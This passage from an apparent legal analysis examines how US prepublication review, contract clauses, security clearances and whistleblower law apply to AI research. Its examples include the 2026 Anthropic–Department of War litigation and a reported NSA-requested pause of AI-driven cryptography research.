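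The appeals court let the five sue because the policies could reasonably discourage people from writing, but it ruled against them on every other point. Niemeyer compared review to a funnel. People must submit a great deal of writing because the purpose is to catch accidental disclosures, but review blocks only protected information. The phrases were broad but tied to identifiable subjects, so a former employee of ordinary intelligence would know what to submit.

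The court acknowledged that a slow review could hold back speech until only historians cared about it. But the policies set target times, and the court found that a few slow reviews of books did not make the whole system unconstitutional. Niemeyer expressly didn't decide whether those reviews had taken too long. The ruling therefore leaves a researcher free to challenge the delay of one paper, which would probably be a stronger case than an attack on all the policies at once.

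Under the ruling, repeating public information is also riskier than *McGehee* might suggest. Niemeyer reasoned that when a former official repeats a leaked fact, readers may take it as confirmation. He accepted that agencies could redact such facts, and even classified facts from after the author had left. The risk probably depends on how the information became public. An author has a good case for repeating something the government has officially released, but a poor one for repeating a leak about secret work the author was in a position to know about.

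The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Snepp*. The Department of Justice pointed out that they had signed their agreements voluntarily, did not claim that all prepublication review was unconstitutional, and sought no relief over any past or pending review. The Court refused to hear the case after its conference of May 19, 2022, according to Certpool's *Timothy H. Edgar, et al. v. Avril D. Haines*, a copy of the docket. The refusal did not endorse the lower court's reasoning, but it left *Snepp* and the four agencies' policies in place.

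### Reform and recent enforcement

In 2017 the congressional intelligence committees directed the Director of National Intelligence to issue a common prepublication review policy for the intelligence agencies. In a 2022 Supreme Court brief, the government still described separate rules for each agency.

The best-known recent enforcement case involved John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser. Bolton submitted a memoir for review in late 2019. After months of changes, the official handling the review told him she saw no remaining classified information, but he published the book in June 2020 without written clearance. A judge refused to block the book because copies had already gone out around the world, but wrote that Bolton had probably put his profits at risk. The Justice Department dropped its lawsuit in 2021.

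In October 2025 a grand jury indicted Bolton on 18 counts of sending or keeping national defense information. Prosecutors alleged that while in office he had sent diary-like notes about his work to two relatives who had no clearances. He pleaded not guilty. The charges concerned the notes, not a failure to submit his book for review. Keeping or sharing private notes can break the law long before there is a manuscript to review, and a researcher who keeps a personal log of classified model tests runs the same risk.

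### An example: a researcher who once tested a model for the government

Suppose an engineer at an AI company gets a clearance in January 2025 to help a defense agency test the company's model on a copy of a military network. Some of the test tasks come from intelligence reports, so the engineer signs both SF 312 and Form 4414. The engineer leaves in June 2026, joins a university and writes a paper on scoring cyber tests. Most such tests record only whether a model completes an attack, but the engineer's method also gives credit for each step.

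| Part of the draft | Does Form 4414 require review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring formula, which the engineer published in 2023 | No | It was public before the engineer had access to any secrets |
| New results on public hacking puzzles | Probably not | The data are public, unless the classified tests suggested which puzzles to use |
| Six ways in which models fail, which the engineer first noticed in the classified tests | Yes | The engineer has reason to believe that the list derives from SCI |
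| A sentence saying that the method worked well in government tests | Yes | It describes activities related to SCI |
| A success rate for the military network, taken from a news leak | Yes, and the engineer would do better to remove it | Repeating it could confirm a secret |
| Criticism of the government's published testing policy | No, if it uses only public facts | It contains and describes no SCI |

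If the engineer had signed only SF 312, no part of the draft would automatically need review, but the engineer would still have to leave out all classified information and check anything that might be classified. An ODNI employee would have to submit the whole paper, including the criticism, if it discussed national security.

The public puzzles are the hardest part to judge, because people can't unlearn what they saw in a classified test. Suppose those tests showed that models often fail when they have to switch between two accounts, and the engineer then picks public puzzles that require it. That choice may come from SCI even though the data contain nothing secret. In his *Snepp* dissent, Stevens cited an old rule of employment law that lets workers take their skills to a new job but not their employer's secrets. The majority held that private employment law had no bearing on the CIA's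 agreement, so the engineer can't safely rely on that rule. It is more practical to ask whether earlier notes or published papers would have led a researcher without a clearance to the same puzzles. If not, the engineer should submit the puzzles too.

The engineer could cut the doubtful passages and publish the rest, but decides to submit the whole draft on September 1, 2026, before showing it to two university colleagues. The form gives the agency 30 working days to respond, which end on October 15 after excluding two federal holidays. If the agency misses that deadline, the engineer still doesn't have permission to share or publish the draft, but can press for a decision or go to court. Meanwhile, the colleagues can write up their own experiments, as long as they don't use the engineer's unreviewed material.

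The engineer's former company is not a party to either agreement, and its other researchers haven't signed them, so they can publish their own work on scoring cyber tests without submitting it for review. If one of them independently finds the same six failures on public data, the engineer's clearance doesn't make that paper subject to review. The company may still have to clear information about a classified contract that it signed itself.

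The separation works only if the secrets stay with the people cleared to know them. If the engineer had told a colleague about the six failures, those failures would still be classified in the colleague's paper. A cleared manager can also reveal classified information by accident, for example by telling a team to drop a particular experiment without explaining why. A company can reduce this risk by having people without clearances choose its open research topics and approve the papers. That would be much harder if most of a team held clearances, as could happen under a proposed clearance rule for AI research on cryptography.

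## When can a publication condition be refused or struck down?

Anyone can refuse a publication condition, but doing so usually means losing the contract, grant or access that comes with it. A court may strike the condition down as an unconstitutional condition, which is a term on a government benefit that makes the recipient give up a constitutional right the government could not take away directly. Researchers are most likely to win such a challenge when the condition covers more than the work the government paid for or lets an official block papers on vague grounds, and least likely to win when the government has given them access to secret information.

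### What the government's money can buy

Nobody has a right to a research grant, so officials can argue that anyone who dislikes the terms is free to turn the money down. The Supreme Court has mostly accepted that argument for terms that define the funded work, but not for terms that control what recipients say elsewhere.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules that barred staff in federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. The five-justice majority reasoned that the government may choose which activities to pay for. A clinic could still offer abortion counseling through a separate program with other money, and its doctors could speak freely on their own time.

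The Court limited that power in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. By six votes to two, the Court struck down the requirement for American groups, reasoning that a group can't hold a belief in its funded work and drop it in its private work. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the government may prefer partners who share its views and that a group with other views could decline the money. In a 2020 follow-up case, the Court held that the groups' legally separate foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights.

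Under these two cases, an agency could probably pay a company for a confidential evaluation of a model and restrict release of the report, but it could not use that payment to control the company's papers about models the agency had no involvement with.

Researchers can also argue that *Rust* does not fully cover even the funded results. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court explained *Rust* as a case about the government paying doctors to deliver its own message. It struck down a limit on the arguments that federally funded lawyers could make for poor clients, because those lawyers spoke for their clients, not the government. A scientist with a grant is closer to the lawyers than to the doctors, because the agency is paying the scientist to find out what is true.

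### The artificial heart contract

The closest precedent for research is *Stanford v. Sullivan*. In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, announced a five-year project on an artificial heart. Two academic institutions would receive about $1.5 million each, under contracts that might require government approval before researchers discussed preliminary results. Philip Oyer, a Stanford surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost 20 years, applied in October. In its proposal, Stanford objected to the approval requirement.

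In June 1990, the institute sent Stanford a contract containing the clause. Stanford signed on condition that the two sides resolve its objections. They negotiated through July and August without success. The institute then withdrew the contract and a week later awarded it to St. Louis University Medical Center, which apparently had not objected.

Under the clause, researchers had to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a written claim, and the officer had another 60 days to decide it. After that they could only go to court. The clause covered "preliminary unvalidated findings" that could lead people to wrong and dangerous conclusions, and findings that might have adverse effects on the public or the agency. It also protected patients' personal details and companies' proprietary information, which Stanford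 did not contest.

In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene ruled for the university four months after *Rust*. The government conceded that it could not impose such a publication restraint on scientists it did not fund, so the remaining question was whether funding the research allowed it to do so. Greene held that it did not.

Greene's first reason was that the clause bound the researchers and not just the project. The doctors in *Rust* could speak freely outside the funded program, but Oyer's team could not discuss its results at any time, no matter who paid. He added that nobody could separate what Oyer had learned on the project from what he already knew without an intolerable inquiry into Oyer's thinking.

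Greene also found the clause too vague. The majority in *Rust* had recognized universities as a traditional sphere of free expression, where the government can't control speech through vague or overly broad funding conditions. Greene asked who would decide whether findings were "validated," how likely a danger had to be, and whether harm to an agency's reputation counted. The contracting officer, who was apparently neither a doctor nor a scientist, could block a report for any objection, so a prudent researcher would publish nothing without permission. Greene also rejected the government's stated aim of sparing patients false hope, because officials have no authority to regulate citizens' hopes.

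The judge ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the approval requirement. St. Louis University had not yet begun human trials, and the government agreed that the change would not significantly harm the university.

The first reason is the weaker one, because the clause covered findings from the funded project, and *Rust* let the government restrict speech within a funded project. The vagueness ruling is firmer, although the Supreme Court has since made such arguments harder to win. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it tolerated a vague "decency" standard for arts grants because vagueness does less harm when the government awards subsidies. But that standard helped officials choose whom to fund and did not let them block what an artist said afterwards.

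No appeals court appears to have reviewed Greene's decision in a published opinion. As a district court ruling, it does not bind other judges, and such clauses continued after it. Universities still reported approval requirements in the 2003–04 survey of troublesome award terms, and a 2015 version of the health department's confidentiality clause still required 45 days' notice before contractors released certain findings.

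### Why Stanford won and Snepp lost

In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the agency review his contract required, even though the case was decided on the basis that the book contained no classified information. In Stanford University v. Sullivan (1991), a federal district court struck down a clause requiring government approval before researchers could publish preliminary results from a federally funded artificial heart project. Stanford had refused to accept the clause and lost the contract as a result.

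| | Stanford | Snepp |
|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | None that the case concerned | Extensive |
| Relationship to the government | An outside institution paid to do research | An employee in a position of trust |
| What he or it had to submit | Preliminary findings with possible bad effects | Anything about the CIA or intelligence |
| What officials could block | Any finding covered by the clause, on any objection | Only classified information |
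| Conduct | Objected before signing and went to court | Promised to submit the book, then did not |

Access to secrets probably mattered most, because the Supreme Court's concern about accidental disclosure makes sense only for someone who knows secrets. Although Snepp had to submit much more for review than Stanford did, the CIA had less power to remove material. The officer reviewing Stanford's work could object to a harmless finding because it might embarrass the agency.

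The position of trust also mattered. In the heart case, the government argued that it could have hired the scientists as employees, so limiting their speech as contractors was less objectionable. Greene rejected this argument because it would apply to almost any activity the government pays for.

A company bound by the defense disclosure clause falls between these two cases. It may never have seen a secret, and the contracting officer has even less guidance than the one in the heart case. But the clause covers only information about the contract or a related program, and the company can't claim the special protection given to universities. No court appears to have decided whether the clause is constitutional.

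### Would the same argument work for dangerous research?

Suppose an agency pays a university to test whether AI models can find flaws in the software that runs power grids. The contract lets the agency hold back working attack code for up to 180 days while utilities repair their systems. An expert has to decide within 30 days whether to hold the code back, and give reasons. The university can publish everything else.

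The government would have a much better case than it had against Stanford. The clause is precise, applies only to what the project produced and ends on a fixed date. The harm would also be harder to reverse, because nobody can recall attack code once it is public, whereas a later paper can correct a mistaken heart study. Courts also defer more to officials about security threats. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, relying partly on the government's assessment of the danger.

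The university's best reply is that Reagan's 1985 directive already lets officials classify dangerous results. If they chose not to, a judge might doubt that the danger was serious. Officials could answer that a short delay restricts less speech than classification, which would shut out foreign students and most of the laboratory for years. That is a good answer for attack code, but it would not justify letting an officer block anything "sensitive." A clause that broad has the same fault as the one in the heart research contract.

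### When an agency punishes a contractor for speaking

Contractors also have some protection against losing work because of what they say. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county, whose governing board ended his contract after he publicly criticized it. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court gave contractors protection similar to that of public employees. The contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the termination. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. The Court did not decide whether companies without an existing contract have the same protection.

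Rules that restrict many people's speech in advance are harder to defend than a single termination. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court considered a law that barred federal employees from taking payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. The challengers included a mail handler who lectured on the Quaker religion and a government microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. The Court struck down the ban for most of the executive branch because the government had not shown enough harm to its work to justify restricting so many people's speech.

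A standard clause in defense contracts also restrains many speakers in advance, but it covers the contract work itself, where the government has a stronger interest. NIST's limit on what consortium members may say about the consortium looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge. If NIST wants to prevent false claims of endorsement, it could ban those claims and leave members free to criticize.

Officials can also pressure a company without using a contract term. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade but may not threaten government action to suppress speech. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easier on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's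 wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

An official may therefore explain the danger of a paper and ask an AI company to hold it back. If the official adds that the company's contract renewal will depend on its answer, the request starts to look like coercion. Many cases will be unclear, because even a polite request may feel like a threat to a company with a $200 million agreement.

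### What courts said in the Anthropic cases

In 2026 two courts reached different conclusions about whether the Department of War had punished Anthropic for its speech. The department wanted permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and defended that position publicly. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut the company out of defense work.

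In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). She ruled for Anthropic again on August 27 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her main evidence came from the government's own documents. In the memo justifying the designation, the government complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press," while officials were still privately telling Anthropic that a deal was very close.

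Lin held that *Umbehr*'s balancing test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond its powers as a customer. The president had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth had barred defense contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to military work. Lin said Anthropic would also win under the balancing test. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government was expected to fight the ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

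On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a related designation under a different statute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's analysis. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the department kept expanding its relationship with the company. The department acted only after Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, and she did not decide the speech question.

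On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

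Under Katsas's reasoning, a company that loses a contract for refusing a publication clause can't win just by showing that it also criticized the clause. But it could still challenge the clause itself, as Stanford did when it lost a contract for refusing a term and won because the term was unconstitutional. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) made an unconstitutional conditions argument for Anthropic in a brief to the appeals court. That argument is easier to make about a publication clause, which restricts speech directly, than about a term on how a customer may use a product.

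### Reports that no agreement may forbid

Under federal whistleblower laws, the defense disclosure clause cannot stop an engineer from giving unclassified contract information to an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing at an agency, even though the clause would do so if read literally.

Under section 2302(b)(13) of title 5 of the United States Code, officials may not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against federal employees unless it contains a statement prescribed by Congress. The statement declares that the agreement's terms "are consistent with and do not supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" employees' existing rights and duties concerning:

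- classified information;
- communications to Congress;
- reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, about lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety;
- any other whistleblower protection.

SF 312 contains this statement. The same law bars officials from enforcing an agreement that forbids employees to report such wrongdoing to Congress, the Special Counsel or an inspector general, even if the agreement includes the statement. An agreement for outsiders who work on intelligence activities may use different wording, but it must make clear that they can still report a substantial violation of law to Congress or an authorized official.

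A 2017 clause, FAR 52.203-19, also limits contractors' own confidentiality agreements. A federal contractor may not require employees or subcontractors to sign anything that stops them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse on a government contract to federal investigators. It must tell its staff that any such ban in an older agreement no longer has effect. The clause does not affect SF 312 or Form 4414, the government's nondisclosure agreements for classified information.

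Two other statutes protect employees of contractors and grantees from retaliation: 10 U.S.C. § 4701 for defense work and 41 U.S.C. § 4712 for most civilian work. They list who may receive a protected report, including members of Congress, inspectors general, the GAO, contract oversight officials, law enforcement and managers at the company who handle misconduct. Employees can't sign these rights away. Workers at intelligence agencies and their contractors have separate channels for classified complaints.

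None of these channels lets anyone publish. Suppose an engineer learns that a manager deleted failed tests from a report to the Army on a model that sorts drone images. The engineer can give the full scores to the Pentagon's inspector general, but posting them online would still require the contracting officer's approval. If the scores are classified, the engineer must send them through a secure channel to someone cleared to see them.

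Federal employees have somewhat wider protection. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. The Supreme Court held that he could claim whistleblower protection because only a regulation, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure. A government scientist who reveals evidence of a serious danger might therefore have a defense against dismissal, even if a regulation forbids the disclosure. The ruling does not cover classified information, and contractors' employees can't rely on it because the statutes that protect them do not list the press among the permitted recipients of disclosures.

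### Negotiating, declining, leaving or suing

A recipient has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can ask the agency to replace approval with a time-limited review, list the grounds for an objection, give reasons in writing and treat silence as consent. Even if the talks fail, Stanford is a good model. It objected to the clause in its proposal and signed only conditionally, so Judge Greene could find that the clause was the only reason it lost the contract.

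Declining an award is often the simplest remedy for a university whose rules require open research. Hogan Lovells (2003) noted that publication restrictions made it harder for many universities to take federal money. Objecting together can also work. In February 2002 the Defense Department circulated a draft that would have required its approval before researchers discussed or published findings from any unclassified research it sponsored. Academics and other critics protested, and the department withdrew the draft without a lawsuit.

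Leaving an agreement after signing is harder than refusing it beforehand. Grant recipients can generally end an award by written notice, and many cooperative agreements let a partner withdraw. A procurement contractor usually has no such right and would be in default if it stopped work. In each case, duties covering existing results may continue after the work ends.

A company that wants to challenge a term in a proposed procurement contract should normally file a bid protest with the GAO or the Court of Federal Claims before proposals are due, or it may lose the right to object. District courts lost their power to hear bid protests in 2001, so a university in Stanford's position might now have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A contractor that claims retaliation for its speech can still seek an order from a district court, as Anthropic did.

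A recipient that has already signed should ask a court to rule on the condition before it publishes, because a court may treat its signature as consent and the paper as a breach of contract. Stanford won its case about 13 months after it lost the contract. That was soon enough to save a five-year project, but it would be too slow for a paper on the flaws of a current AI model.

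## Can the NSA control AI research on cryptography that it did not fund?

The NSA has no known legal power to stop a company from studying cryptography with its own money, or to review the resulting papers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused such research at the agency's request in autumn 2026, according to Reuters' sources. The NSA has since proposed rules that could bind their researchers more firmly than a request.

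### From open publication to a reported pause

As late as July 2026, AI companies were openly publishing attacks on ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with the company's model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

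Cryptographers became more worried in October, after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the field's best-known experts were concerned about where such advances would lead.

The companies were also warning the government privately. VandeHei reported that they told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpectedly fast progress. Constantin (2026) writes in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* that, according to Axios, the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

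The story became public within a week:

- On November 30, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported an instruction from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The same day, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption built to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers judged impractical.
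- On December 2, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It cited private disclosures from AI companies.
- On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
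- On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement.
- On December 6, Axios and Reuters each published accounts of the pause, and Reuters described the proposed rules.

On December 2, the NSA issued a statement calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

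In the joint statement, posted by Anthropic (2026), the two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when," and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines.

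### Did all three companies pause?

In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI neither announced nor denied a pause. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. But Geo News' version of the Reuters story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused and that Google had effectively stopped its work in November. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October.

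The dates are less certain than the basic story. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) placed the order in the week before December 6, but also reported that Anthropic had stopped in October. Both dates can be right only if Anthropic stopped before the order came. The *Times* account, in which the NSA made its request weeks earlier, fits Reuters' dates better.

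If Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, the hold did not stop the company from publishing an attack on one family of encryption methods on November 30. It may have finished that work before the hold, or the NSA may have objected only to research on encryption in current use. The companies said in their joint statement that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to the published papers.

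"Pause" could also mean several things. A company might stop looking for new attacks but keep measuring what its models can do, or it might move all the work to the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which would be consistent with either arrangement.

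### What the NSA has proposed

Reuters reported three proposals, which the NSA had already shared with AI companies:

1. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
2. The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
3. Companies would limit how far commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

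Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how it would impose them or which agency would enforce them. Reuters also could not determine how widely the NSA planned to apply the rules or how it would enforce a clearance requirement. People outside the government therefore cannot tell whether the rules would cover a university mathematician who rents a commercial model.

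The second proposal comes closest to prepublication review. If the company only had to show the NSA a finding first, it could still publish afterwards. But if the company had to wait for a reply, the rule would work as prior approval unless the NSA had to reply by a deadline.

The third proposal would affect people who never deal with the NSA. A graduate student testing a new cipher could still publish whatever they found, but an AI model might refuse to help them find it. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards of this kind to their commercial and internal models. A company may restrict its own product without legal authority from the government, so this proposal requires the least legal authority.

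### Which legal basis could support the controls?

| Possible basis | Could it stop private research? | Could it stop a paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing defense contracts | Very unlikely | Only if the paper contains information covered by the contract |
| Model-testing agreements | Unknown, because the texts are secret | Unknown |
| Classification of reported findings | Not directly, but it could limit who may continue the work | Yes, if the finding has the necessary link to the government |
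| Individual clearances | No | Yes, if the author's paper contains secrets or needs review |
| Voluntary compliance | Yes, while the company agrees | Yes, while the company agrees |

Contracts are a poor explanation for the pause. The standard defense disclosure clause does not let officials halt a contractor's unrelated work, and the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with AI companies would not normally cover all of the developers' work in mathematics. The explanation is even weaker for Anthropic, because the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 trying to exclude the company from defense work.

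A testing agreement is more plausible because the companies told CAISI, among other bodies. It could include a promise to report dangerous findings or to consult before publishing them. The companies' description of "close consultation" is consistent with such a promise, but equally consistent with an informal arrangement. The June 2026 executive order lets the NSA's director decide which models the order covers, but gives the director no power over what companies discover with them.

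Classification is the strongest legal tool, but it applies only to information with a link to the government. If a company finds a weakness on its own and sends it to the NSA, the agency can classify its own analysis, such as a note that the weakness affects a particular military radio. On the best reading of the rules, the company's original finding still belongs to the company and stays unclassified.

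The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so under the department's classification manual the agency could try to buy rights to the finding, or the company could request protection for it. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

Under the arrangement reported by the *Times*, officials could argue that future results were produced for the government if a small company team takes assignments from the NSA, uses its secret material or works under its direction. The argument would be much weaker if the team only told the NSA what it was doing. A company that agrees to coordinate should therefore put in writing who owns the results and who decides on publication.

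That leaves voluntary compliance, which fits the public evidence best. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton called cooperation essential and said the companies had committed to act responsibly in the White House Accord, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Six AI companies signed that accord with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Clayton's appeal to it therefore adds political pressure but no duty that a court would enforce.

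A company that only agreed to a request can legally resume its research at any time, but it might hesitate because the same government buys its products and has already used export controls against Anthropic's models. If an official had threatened such a penalty to suppress a paper, the company could challenge the threat as coercion under *Vullo*, but no public account of the pause describes an explicit threat. VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, which seems fair because outsiders can't see the terms and a company that agrees to them has no ruling to appeal.

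### What a clearance would change

A security clearance gives the government no ownership of what a researcher already knew, so it does not turn their earlier work into government information. A clearance requirement would matter mainly because the researcher would have to sign nondisclosure forms, which can impose a lifelong duty to submit work for government review, and would gain access to secrets.

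Suppose that in September 2026 a mathematician at an AI company finds a faster way to attack a common cipher and records it in dated notes. The mathematician receives a security clearance in January 2027. In February the NSA tells them, under Form 4414, that it has known a similar method for years and that the method also works against a foreign military system.

The September notes are still private work, and a colleague who never attended the briefing could publish the method from them. The mathematician can't reveal what the NSA told them, and would be wise to submit any later paper on the method for review, because the briefing might have influenced its choice of examples. Even publishing the old notes unchanged could cause a dispute, since officials might say that a knowledgeable reader could infer something from the author's silence about the foreign system, or from a hint about it.

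Once briefed, the mathematician also loses the manual's special protection for independent researchers, which applies only to people without access to secrets on the same subject. Officials could still classify a later discovery only if it had the usual link to the government, but that link would be easier to argue if the discovery drew on what the NSA had said.

If everyone who works on cryptography needs a clearance, the company has no uncleared colleague who could write the paper.

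A clearance rule would also divide research teams by nationality, because the US government ordinarily gives clearances only to citizens. Reuters noted that US AI companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or restrict key research to American staff. One of its sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and no longer be allowed to read it. A clearance rule alone would not cause this, because officials would first have to classify the work lawfully.

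Agreeing to secrecy can also bring research under export controls. The Commerce Department's control list includes some technology for defeating encryption. If a company promises the NSA that it will withhold a result covered by the list, it could lose the fundamental research exemption and need a license before showing the result to a foreign employee, even if the result is unclassified.

### Could the government make the rules binding?

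Cryptography has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act's rules on weapons design, though Congress could try to enact one. Section 798 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to disclose codes and code-breaking methods, but only if the information is classified.

Any new law would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the arms export rules of the time were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing their cryptographic ideas.

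That opinion concerned broad rules that covered academic ideas, so it does not settle the present question. A law limited to working attacks on widely used encryption, with short deadlines and quick access to a judge, would be much easier to defend than a rule that gave the NSA control of all "sensitive" cryptography. Reuters described the clearance proposal as potentially the most stringent US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

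### The Adleman grant and the 1981 review system

The NSA faced a similar problem around 1980, when university researchers began publishing serious work on cryptography. Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, had applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant. The foundation sent proposals involving cryptography to the NSA for technical comment. In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his proposal, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, telephoned him to say that the NSA wanted to fund it instead.

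Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he feared that its terms could lead to review or classification of his work. NSA funding could have created the link to the government that classification requires. After the dispute became public, officials agreed that both the NSA and the National Science Foundation could fund cryptography, so researchers could still get civilian funding.

Inman also sought a more general arrangement. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered a compulsory system but in February 1981 recommended a voluntary one, as an experiment:

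1. Authors would send the NSA their cryptography manuscripts before publication if they chose to.
2. The NSA would review each paper promptly and explain any request for changes, as far as security allowed.
3. If the author disagreed, a five-member committee could give its opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser three.
4. The author would make the final decision.

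George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary restraints were unnecessary and would damage research. He had already faced a compulsory restraint in 1978, when the government put a secrecy order on his patent application for a cipher device, then lifted it after protests.

Some researchers sent papers to the NSA in the following years. A complete count of the papers submitted and changed is hard to find, so one can't tell from the record how much the system kept secret or whether it kept anything important from an adversary.

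The 1981 plan gave authors more protection than the 2026 proposals are reported to offer. Authors would have received an explanation and an outside opinion, and they could have published even if the NSA objected. A first-look rule with those features would be a modest burden, particularly if the NSA had to answer within a few weeks.

Voluntary restraint may also be more effective now than in 1981, when the NSA needed the cooperation of scattered academics, any of whom could refuse. In 2026 it could restrain much of the most advanced American work by persuading three companies. Adleman could turn down the agency's money and look for another sponsor, but an employee whose company agrees to a pause can't easily find another model as capable.

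### Should the government decide who sees the results?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the NSA should be able to control AI research on cryptography that it did not fund. In a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption something of a special case. He said the government had correctly decided that it gets to determine "who sees what when." His position goes further than the joint statement, in which the companies described consultation rather than a government decision.

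The main security argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, officials feared that China could steal the companies' work. A method for breaking common encryption would be unusually valuable to a thief, because a spy agency could use it to read messages it had already intercepted, and the victims wouldn't know. A pause reduces this risk more than better computer security can, because nobody can steal a method that was never developed.

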